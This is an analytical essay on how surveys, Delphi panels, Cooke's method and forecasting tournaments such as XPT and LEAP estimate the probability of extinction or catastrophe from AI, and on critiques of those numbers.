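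The figure of 10% now appears often. It is roughly Hubinger's number, Nanda's minimum and the median answer in the latest large survey of AI researchers. This agreement is weak evidence for the figure, because these people read one another and may have borrowed it. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes an extreme case. The median answer from 241 language models was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of the answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower spread than among human experts. According to the paper, the models probably echo their training data, which includes published polls of experts. If so, their agreement adds hardly any evidence beyond those polls.

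### Delphi rounds

Researchers who want one figure from many experts need some way to combine them. Putting everyone in a room is the obvious way, but people defer to whoever is most senior or sounds most certain. The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, keeps the exchange of arguments and does without the room:

1. Each expert privately writes down an estimate and the reasons for it.
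2. A facilitator sends everyone a summary, usually the median, the range of the middle half of the answers, and the reasons, without names.
3. Each expert revises the estimate or explains why it should stand.
4. The facilitator repeats this until the answers stop moving, and typically reports the last median.

Suppose four members of a panel put the annual chance that a laboratory starts an epidemic at 0.01%, and a fifth says 1%. The fifth argues that the others have assumed that staff notice every exposure. If the four had overlooked this, they will raise their estimates, and the panel will have learned something it would have missed by simply voting. But the fifth member might instead drop to 0.01% just because it is uncomfortable to disagree with everyone else. The estimates converge in both cases, so convergence alone is weak evidence of accuracy, and readers also need to know which arguments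 changed people's estimates.

### Cooke's method

The Delphi method gives the worst judge on a panel as much weight as the best. The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a method that weights experts by how well they do on test questions whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't.

For each question, an expert gives a range with a 90% chance of containing the true value, and a middle value that the truth is equally likely to fall above or below. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true value below the range, nine in its lower half, nine in its upper half and one above it. To measure how far an expert departs from this pattern, the analyst calculates

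2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

where N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the share of true values that fell in each of the four places, and pᵢ is the expected share (5%, 45%, 45%, 5%). The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, which the analyst reads off a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A second score, for information, is higher for experts who give narrow ranges. Without it, someone could do well by giving ranges so vague that they were useless.

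The weight is the product of the two scores, and the analyst can exclude anyone whose calibration falls below a cutoff, here 5%. In this invented example, each expert's misses fall equally above and below the ranges:

| | Misses in 20 (2 expected) | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 0.62 | 1.0 | 0.62 | 80% | 2% |
| Ben | 6 | 0.105 | 1.5 | 0.16 | 20% | 10% |
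| Chloe | 8 | 0.006 | 2.5 | 0.015 | 0 | 30% |

A plain average of the three estimates is 14%, while the weighted average is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%. Chloe gave the most precise answers and the highest estimate, but her estimate gets zero weight because the true value fell outside her 90% ranges on eight of the twenty questions. Scores drop steeply as misses increase, so two more misses were enough to remove most of Ben's influence. With only 20 questions, some of that could be bad luck.

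Test questions are hard to find for global catastrophes because they should require the same skill as the question the expert is being asked to assess. An analyst can test a volcanologist on eruptions at less familiar volcanoes, but there are no previous human extinctions on which to test an expert on extinction risk.

An analyst could instead score experts on related questions that will soon have answers. AI researchers have made many such forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that, in a 2023 survey, they gave several milestones at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028, including building a payment processing site. But these scores would reward people for knowing how fast the technology improves. The chance of extinction also depends on whether people can control systems far more capable than today's and on what governments do about them, which the same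 people might judge poorly.

Experts' estimates of small probabilities are also hard to check, because a short record with no events is weak evidence that an expert is accurate, just as it is weak evidence that nuclear deterrence works. If an expert gives a 0.1% chance to each of a hundred unrelated events, and the true chance of each is 1%, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens and the record doesn't reveal that her estimates were ten times too low.

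### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known figures on AI come from surveys in which each person answers once and every answer counts equally. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. A large sample reduces the error that comes from questioning only some of the field, but it can't correct a mistake that the whole field makes.

In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at six leading venues for AI research, about 20,000 people, and 2,778 replied. In its general question on extinction, it asked how probable it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", without setting a date by which this would happen. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a median of 5% and a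 mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who got this wording.

AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026, as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the details:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | About 20,000 | 19,874 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Respondents analysed | 2,778 | 1,580 |
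| Median, general question | 5% | 10% |
| Mean, general question | 16.2% | 18.3% |

The often-quoted 1,489 answers from 2024 combine responses to three wordings of the question. Their mean was 18.2%. About 51% of the answers were at least 10%, and 26% were at least 25%.

The median doubled between the two surveys, while the mean rose by only two points. People like round numbers, and if many answer exactly 5% or 10%, the median will tend to jump from one to the other. Sandkühler and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023 gave at least 10%, depending on the wording. So the median could have doubled if at most about one researcher in eight had moved from below 10% to 10% or above. The doubling could also have come from a change in who replied, since the response rate fell by a third.

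### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

Nobody can answer less than 0%, but people can answer 80% or 90%, and a few of them pull the mean up a long way. Ten invented answers reproduce the 2023 figures exactly:

0%, 0%, 1%, 1%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 80%

The median is 5% and the mean is 16.2%. The two highest estimates account for nearly three-quarters of the mean. If the person who said 80% hadn't replied, the mean would be 9.1% and the median would still be 5%.

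Which average to use depends on its purpose. Someone who thinks the ten experts are equally likely to be right should use the mean, because on that assumption it is the overall chance of catastrophe. The median protects against careless or frivolous answers, but it also ignores how high the highest estimates are. It would stay at 5% even if the four highest estimates were all 99%.

Some forecasters use a third average, the geometric mean of the odds. It gives more influence to very small answers, so an analyst has to decide what the two zeros meant. The average is 4.1% if each meant 1 in 1,000, and 1.1% if each meant 1 in a million. The median is the same under both readings, and the mean barely changes. A journalist could therefore honestly report a risk of 1%, 5% or 16% from the same ten people's answers.

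### Who chooses to answer

In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and the physicist Greg Kestin polled the audience before and after. Of about 180 people there, 89 answered both times. Before the talk, their median estimate was in the 40–60% band and their mean was 50.5%. AI researchers asked almost the same question had given a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. An hour later, the audience's median was in the 60–80% band and its mean was 56.9%.

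Much of the gap is presumably due to self-selection, because people who spend an evening on a book with that title tend to be worried already. But Kestin and Soares also changed the question, telling people to assume that AI companies would go ahead largely unimpeded. Their respondents chose one of seven probability bands, whereas the researchers had written in a number. Only one band was below 5%, so about half of the researchers' answers would have fallen in it or on its edge. Someone without a firm view might well choose a band near the middle, which was about 50%.

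The AI Impacts surveys could suffer from the same problem in a milder form. In 2023, 85% of the people invited didn't reply. If every one of them would have answered zero, the true median would be zero. Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that nothing like this happened:

- The invitation mentions only "the future of AI progress", so most people don't know that the survey will ask about extinction.
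- Of those who answered anything, 95% reached the end, so few can have left in disgust at the questions.
- Only 10.3% said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs.
- Those who had given the subject little or very little thought had a median of 5%, the same as everyone else.

The last of these is the most persuasive, because it shows that enthusiasts didn't produce the 5%. It is weaker evidence about the people who never replied. A researcher who thinks all such forecasting is worthless may delete the invitation, and differs from one who has never considered the matter. In 2024, Grace gave people who declined a link where they could explain why. Only twelve responded, and two of them gave reasons connected with their opinions about AI risk.

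She also checked the response rates of identifiable groups. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who took their first degree in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate and thought extinction or disempowerment more likely. These distortions are modest, and the second, if anything, makes the published figure too low. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues.

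Critics have called the 15% response rate of Grace's survey low. Grace replies that an analysis of 199 surveys led her to expect about 10% for a mailing of this size, and that a larger recent survey of AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues, had a response rate of only 4%. Her survey is therefore a good one of its kind, though a typical response rate can still leave a biased sample. Only 3% of respondents in what is apparently the same O'Donovan survey named existential risk as their main concern. This is consistent with Grace's results, because someone can think there is a 5% chance of disaster and still worry more about problems that are nearly certain.

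A more recent poll shows why the sample matters as much as the headline result. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. This appears to be the poll by the publication Cybernews that is described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. In that poll, 39.2% wanted to slow down and 15.7% wanted a pause, a total of 54.9%, while 25.5% would keep the current pace.

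The Cybernews poll had 103 respondents. Even if they had been a random sample, the margin of error would be nearly ten points either way, so the poll can't establish a majority. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, 34% preferred a slower pace over the next five years, 34% a faster one and 29% the current one. Opinion may well have shifted in the two years between, which included several serious accidents with AI agents, but the samples and questions also differ, so the polls can't show how much of the change is real. A wish to slow down is a view about policy and doesn't translate into a probability.

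### How the question is worded

AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one of three versions of its extinction question. One is general, another adds "within the next 100 years", and the third covers only extinction or disempowerment that results from human inability to control advanced AI.

The third version is narrower than the first because it leaves out catastrophes in which people stay in control of AI and use it to destroy themselves, so its probability can't be higher. Yet in 2023 its median estimate was 10%, compared with 5% for the other two. A description of how a disaster would happen often makes it easier to imagine, and people tend to judge easily imagined events as more likely. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted himself, but the researchers' answers were inconsistent as a group.

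Their forecasts of progress are even less consistent. In the 2024 survey, the median forecast gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and an even chance of automating every occupation by 2098. Since an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, the two dates should be close, but they are 56 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. It also warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Grace agrees that individual experts must be fairly inaccurate, since they differ so much, but points out that their combined judgement could still be good.

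The phrase "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" is also easy to misreport. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes the median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The survey doesn't support that, because respondents could have been thinking of a world in which everyone lives and machines make all the decisions. Grace says there is some evidence that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the probability. A summary could keep the 10% and mention both extinction and disempowerment.

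Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raises a broader objection, that framing the questions around extinction promotes the idea. The objection has some merit, since people who are asked for a number usually give one. But half of the respondents in 2023 were asked about everyday harms such as misinformation before the survey mentioned extinction, and the answers to all the extinction questions were similar. Some critics also suspect that AI Impacts slants its surveys to please its funders. Grace replies that money for this work has been easy to find, and that much of it goes to paying respondents about $50 each to reduce bias. AI Impacts has also published a reanalysis of the 2023 survey with the code, so readers can check the analysis themselves.

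### Percentages and odds

The most awkward evidence for anyone who relies on these figures is that answers can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In an experiment described in a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute report by Karger and colleagues, people saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave the probability of extinction as "1 in X" instead of as a percentage. Grace says in the AI Impacts FAQ that their answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. A fall of a full six orders would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

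One explanation is that percentages make people think of whole numbers from 0 to 100, so anyone who believes that something is very unlikely but possible writes 1% or 2% rather than a less convenient figure like 0.0001%. The other format has its own bias, because a person who has just read about lightning, a very rare cause of death, may settle on a similarly low probability. If the examples had been house fires and car crashes, the answers would probably have been higher. The experiment shows that the participants had no stable probability in mind, but it doesn't show which format produced more accurate answers.

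Grace doubts that the problem affects her respondents much. A researcher who believed the probability was 0.0001% but felt obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, so an answer of 5 is hard to explain this way. Many others answered 10% or 50%, and they are unlikely to have meant something minuscule either. She adds that, as far as she knows, the result has appeared only once. Researchers who have thought a great deal about the subject also give figures similar to or slightly higher than those of the rest. If the percentages were merely a slip, one would expect that much thought to have lowered them.

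Her point about whole numbers is good, and AI researchers handle small probabilities more often than most people do. The last argument is weaker, because people who already fear AI have more reason to spend time thinking about it.

Grace calls the exact numbers rough estimates and doesn't put much trust in them. She told New Scientist that the important thing is the "general belief in a non-minuscule risk", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*. She thinks the surveys refute the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried, and give a reason to investigate further. Most of the objections don't undermine this more modest claim. A great many researchers evidently don't dismiss the danger, whether the median is 5% or 10%, and even if the sample leans a little towards the worried.

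But the odds format calls into question whether the experts think the risk is minuscule. AI Impacts already assigns its question wordings at random, so it could largely settle this by asking some of its next respondents for odds and showing them examples that range from the very rare to the fairly common. If their median stayed near 1 in 20, the objection would be much weaker.

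## Do forecasters or subject specialists give the better estimates?

Unlike the AI Impacts surveys, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 gave people who disagreed a chance to argue with each other. The psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to organise the tournament, which lasted four months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 specialists. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The institute offered rewards for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

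The organisers hoped that the specialists' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would produce one good set of estimates. Instead, they got the two sets compared earlier. The median specialist gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

### How to reward a forecast of extinction

A normal forecasting tournament waits for the event and then pays whoever came closest. That fails for extinction, and the reason is easy to see from the Brier score, a common scoring rule. If a forecaster announces a probability q, the penalty is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. Someone who really believes the probability is p therefore expects a penalty of

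p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is smallest when q = p, so it pays to be honest. But nobody can collect a penalty after extinction. The first term drops out, and the second is smallest at q = 0 whatever the forecaster believes.

The organisers therefore used most of the money to reward other things, as Astral Codex Ten explains. They paid for persuasive arguments and for accurate forecasts of smaller events that could lead to a catastrophe, such as a limited nuclear exchange. They also paid people for accurately guessing what other participants would forecast, which is called reciprocal scoring. If the others' median turns out to be 3%, someone who guessed 4% earns more than someone who guessed 10%.

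Reciprocal scoring is supposed to reward honest work indirectly. If everyone studies the question, and study brings people closer to the truth, the best way to predict the others' estimates is to work out the right answer. The method did as well as ordinary scoring in a test on the effects of Covid-19 policies. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), doubt that it works for AI, because there is so little evidence on extinction that study may not bring anyone closer to the truth. And now that the tournament's medians are public, participants in a future tournament could simply guess that the others will stay near those medians.

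### The figures for each hazard

These are the median estimates of extinction by 2100. The figures for AI and nuclear war come from specialists in those subjects.

| Cause | Specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
| Any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |

In percentage points, specialists and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. But for extinction, the specialists' estimate was between seven and eight times the superforecasters' on both hazards, so the wide gap on AI mostly reflects that both groups thought AI the more likely cause. Astral Codex Ten suggests one reason is that AI, unlike bombs, could deliberately hunt down the last survivors in bunkers and on remote islands.

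The specialists' estimates were further apart than the two groups' medians. A quarter of the AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more, a 48-fold range. The highest quarter of the superforecasters' estimates started at only 1%.

People who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Knowledge of one hazard can't easily explain this, since hardly anyone is an expert on all three. Temperament or a general view of how fragile civilisation is could explain it.

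People who estimate these risks disagree even about how to rank them. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen at 0.01%, about a seventh of the chance from nuclear war. Toby Ord ranked the two the other way round, with 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war over a century. His figures also cover catastrophes that leave survivors, but that wider definition should raise his figure for nuclear war too, so it doesn't explain the reversal.

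Specialists and superforecasters agreed much more closely on questions with good records. They gave similar forecasts for global warming and for how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. Astral Codex Ten calculates a historical base rate of about 20% for a natural plague by 2100. The specialists estimated 8% and the superforecasters 4%. Both groups had apparently adjusted for modern medicine, though their adjustments differed by a factor of two.

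### Why neither side moved

If two people share all their evidence and reason well from it, their estimates should move closer together. Karger and colleagues report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, although both could earn money by persuading people. They think participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, which is less likely to be exposed when nobody will check the forecast for decades. As evidence, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

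The first of those findings has a more charitable explanation. Someone who sincerely expected ordinary progress for ten years and a disaster once AI becomes much more capable than people would also make extreme forecasts only at long range. The overestimate of other people's worry is better evidence of bias, but it is an error about the other participants, and someone can make that error and still be right about AI.

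Participants gave more mundane reasons for the failure to converge. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was unusually worried about AI, wrote that the organisers had spread the debate over 59 questions, when he would have preferred to focus on a few important ones. He noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, though he saw only part of the tournament. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and he never got them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Another participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then waiting more than a week for comments and forgetting the details in the meantime. Given these conditions, the failure to converge is weaker evidence of closed-mindedness than it first appears.

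It also matters who the specialists were. Concern about extinction is common in the effective altruism movement, and about 42% of the specialists had attended one of its meetings, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Dropout was also higher among the specialists, at 51% compared with 19%. As with people who answer surveys, the specialists who stayed may have been more worried than their colleagues.

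Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, was not a participant but changed his estimate more than most of the participants did. After reading the results, he lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 33% to between 20% and 25%. He admitted that this was still far above anything the tournament could justify, and remarked that the two groups had set an example by refusing to change their estimates.

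The institute tried again in 2023 with fewer questions and the smaller group described earlier, 11 people sceptical of the risk from AI and 11 concerned about it. It asked them to look for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change somebody's mind. A good crux will be settled soon, and its answer would bring the two sides closer to agreement.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that neither side moved much towards the other. Even one of the best short-term cruxes found, meaning questions whose answers might change people's minds, was expected to close the gap by only about 1 percentage point out of roughly 20. This is an average over the possible answers, so it could mean a small shift that is nearly certain or one chance in ten of a ten-point shift. Either way, most of the disagreement would probably remain after the participants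 learned what they expected to learn in the next few years. Much of it came from general differences in how they saw the world, which may be why arguments about AI in particular had so little effect.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that both groups had badly underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what then happened:

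| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The specialists made better forecasts than the superforecasters on all four AI results. They gave the olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1, but that assumes the results are independent. Rapid general progress in AI would raise all four scores together, so the evidence still favours the specialists, but by much less than 65 to 1.

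The specialists did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high, and the specialists' 60 times.

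In both fields, the specialists expected faster technical change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts better on AI but worse on hydrogen. Perhaps the AI specialists understood their field better, but specialists of every kind may also tend to expect rapid change in their own subject. Four AI questions are too few to show which explanation is right.

Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the specialists answering in their own fields did not differ significantly in accuracy. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant failed to beat two very simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. Many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't occur, which suits such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good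 deal, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

Someone who wants a short-range forecast would do better to combine the participants' answers than to choose between the two groups. The scores offer little help with extinction, because the institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and how large they thought the long-term risks were. Superforecasters earned their title on questions that were settled within about two years. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor advised anyone using the tournament's AI estimates to prefer the superforecasters' to the specialists', but the later scores make that advice harder to defend.

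### What an error about AI progress implies for extinction

An estimate of the risk of extinction from AI combines two judgements: whether people will build very capable AI by the date in question, and how likely extinction is if they do. The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but this bears mainly on the first judgement, so it does not by itself show that they underestimated the danger. The tournament's data can be used to check how much of the gap between their estimates and the specialists' this error could explain.

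After the tournament, the organisers asked superforecasters to suppose that artificial general intelligence, AI that roughly matches people in all areas, would exist by 2070. Their median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.38% to 1%, which is still a third of the specialists' 3%. Doubts about progress therefore seem to account for a factor of 2.6 in the eightfold gap, and something else must account for the remaining factor of three.

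McCluskey similarly guessed that about half the disagreement was over how powerful AI would become this century. The rest was presumably over whether people could control such systems, and whether a disaster would kill everyone or just a great many people. An AI winning an olympiad medal would be little evidence on either question. When the institute went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most didn't want to change their answers.

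The errors still matter, because faster progress leaves governments and companies less time to prepare, and someone who was wrong about how soon AI would do mathematics may also have been wrong about its eventual abilities. They are a reason for the superforecasters to raise their estimates somewhat, but they don't show that the specialists' 3% was right. Humanity's survival until 2100 wouldn't settle the matter either. The superforecasters gave it a probability of 99.6% and the specialists 97%, so it would favour the superforecasters' estimate by only 1.03 to 1.

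### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute now surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly, in what it calls the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. Its ninth round, in May and June 2026, asked about catastrophe under different assumptions about progress. In the slow scenario AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probabilities that AI will cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period:

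| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which fits the last two columns, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

Even when told to assume rapid progress, the LEAP experts put the probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The specialists in the 2022 tournament gave 20% without that assumption. Both groups used the same threshold for a catastrophe, so the difference probably comes from who was on the panel, since LEAP recruited people who know about AI and the tournament recruited people who had studied catastrophic risks. If so, specialist estimates depend a good deal on which specialists are surveyed.

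The superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than the experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70% chance that an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% from the experts and 35% from the public. Assuming such an event would happen, experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031, or roughly 15% to 18% overall. The 2031 forecast can be scored soon, unlike one about extinction.

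Tetlock is also involved in a project that asks AI systems to forecast losses on a scale from a thousand lives to a tenth of humanity. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that the systems put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. He sees an advantage in the scale, because smaller losses can be observed and might provide evidence about larger ones. But they might be weak evidence if small accidents come from faulty software and enormous ones would come from systems that resist control.

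Combining LEAP's two sets of figures into one overall risk requires the probability of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025) pointed out that an earlier round instead asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that slow, moderate or rapid progress best matched what had happened. The institute then reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios.

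The share of a panel that an expert expects to choose a scenario can be very different from the probability she gives that scenario. Suppose she is certain that progress will fall just short of the rapid scenario, and expects 60% of the panel to choose "moderate" and 40% to choose "rapid". She would answer 40% for rapid, and the report would present this as her probability of rapid progress. But she thinks there is no chance that rapid progress will happen, or that "rapid" will be the panel's most popular choice.

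A related criticism was that the slow scenario was quite ambitious, and someone who expected even less progress would still have to choose it as the best match. The institute accepted that it should have described each figure as the chance that a scenario would be the best match of the three, and promised to correct the report.

The dispute doesn't affect the 2026 risk figures directly, because those start by assuming a scenario. It does affect what anyone can conclude from them. Leaving out the moderate scenario for simplicity, a 20% chance of rapid progress would give an overall risk by 2100 of about 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%. A 50% chance would give 6%. (Medians don't combine exactly in this way, so both totals are rough.)

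### The case against using any of these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think officials should ignore all such estimates for AI, whoever makes them. They start from the idea that a government which restricts what people may do owes them reasons they could reasonably accept. They argue that a probability supplies such a reason only if somebody can explain where it came from, and that there are only three ways to do so.

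One way to estimate a risk is by induction from similar past events. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from other drivers' accidents, and the estimate might vary by only 20% or so depending on which drivers are counted. For extinction caused by AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

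Another way to estimate a risk is to deduce it from a theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, and data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nobody has an equivalent theory of AI. Some researchers estimate when AI will match people by comparing its computing power with the brain's, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions much less certain than those for asteroids, and the comparison doesn't address whether people could control such an AI.

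Critics say that these estimates rest only on personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the reasons that forecasters in the tournament gave and found speculation instead of models. In one story, an AI cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally wipes out humanity. The 75th-percentile estimate among AI specialists is at least 100 times the 25th-percentile estimate among superforecasters.

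A reader of their essay raised a further difficulty. An astronomer can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact by assuming that nobody tries to deflect the asteroid. AI has no equivalent starting point, because people build it, and companies try to make it controllable simply to sell it. An estimate "without safeguards" therefore describes a world that is hard to imagine clearly. LEAP's scenarios help a little because they specify the speed of progress, but they don't specify what people do about safety.

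Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't use a forecaster's track record to judge whether to trust their estimates of very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. If the events' true probabilities range from 0 to 100%, they calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better, or about a trillion if the forecasts are judged by the Brier score. They conclude that overestimating tiny risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

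That conclusion is too strong. In the example, the two people forecast different events, so the luck in each score hides the small difference in skill, and only one event in a hundred is rare enough for the 1% floor to matter. If both forecast the same events, the number needed under the logarithmic score falls from a hundred million to about 100,000. If the events are also limited to those with true probabilities below 1%, it falls to about 1,100. Larger overestimates are even easier to detect. If somebody gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen, and there would be only a 5% chance of that if the 1% were right.

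The only part of the argument that still holds is that it is hard to find test events that require the same skill as a forecast about AI, a problem that also limits Cooke's method.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who doubt that AI can change the world are less likely to become AI researchers, and in the AI safety community a high estimate can be a sign of commitment. Both reasons seem plausible, but a third is weaker. The logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty for giving 0% to something that happens, so they say an unsure forecaster should choose a figure near the top of her range. They concede in a footnote that her best expected score comes from reporting her average. If she is equally unsure between 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the average is 3.7%. That is higher than her middle value, but it is her overall probability, so she isn't exaggerating by reporting it.

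In September 2026, with estimates of this kind in the news, Narayanan and Kapoor republished their essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They say that the newer figures are no more rigorous than those of 2024. They object to officials and readers who see a percentage and assume that a tested method produced it. They add that they don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone and aren't against forecasting in general. Narayanan advises LEAP, which he considers extremely valuable.

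### Replies

Molly Hickman, who worked on the 2022 tournament before joining the forecasting site Metaculus, answered the original essay in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). Like Karger, she argues that people who refuse to give numbers make forecasts anyway, and she cites Narayanan and Kapoor's own use of the vague word "negligible". They fairly answer that numbers are misunderstood too. As chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for example, Lina Khan called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of disaster at only 15%.

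Numbers do have an advantage over words, because other people can check them for consistency. Hickman's example shows this, probably by accident. She imagines someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a huge cyberattack that uses AI, and would raise the extinction figure to one in a thousand if the attack happened. A 1% chance of an attack that would raise the risk to one in a thousand contributes one in 100,000 to the total risk. That is ten times the person's original estimate, so the three beliefs can't all be right. If the same person had said "very unlikely", "unlikely" and "more worrying", nobody could have found the mistake.

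She also argues that estimates are useful when they change. On Metaculus, the combined forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. Commentators were contradicting one another during those weeks. The forecasts responded to news, but that news was about troops and threats, whose meaning people broadly understood. The participants in the 2023 project couldn't find equivalent news for AI.

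Hickman thought that tracking who was right about AI progress would show whose view of the technology to trust. The scores published in 2025 give this idea only limited support. They suggest that the superforecasters were too conservative about AI progress, but they show no link between people's short-range accuracy and their beliefs about the larger risks.

She thinks the events that might lead to a catastrophe matter more to policymakers than the final number. Harford makes a similar point with the example of a computer manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The forecast may have been perfectly accurate, but the company made mainframes and had given little thought to whether customers would want those or laptops and games consoles. By that standard, the 2023 project's search for cruxes may have been more useful than either group's estimate, even though its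 results were disappointing.

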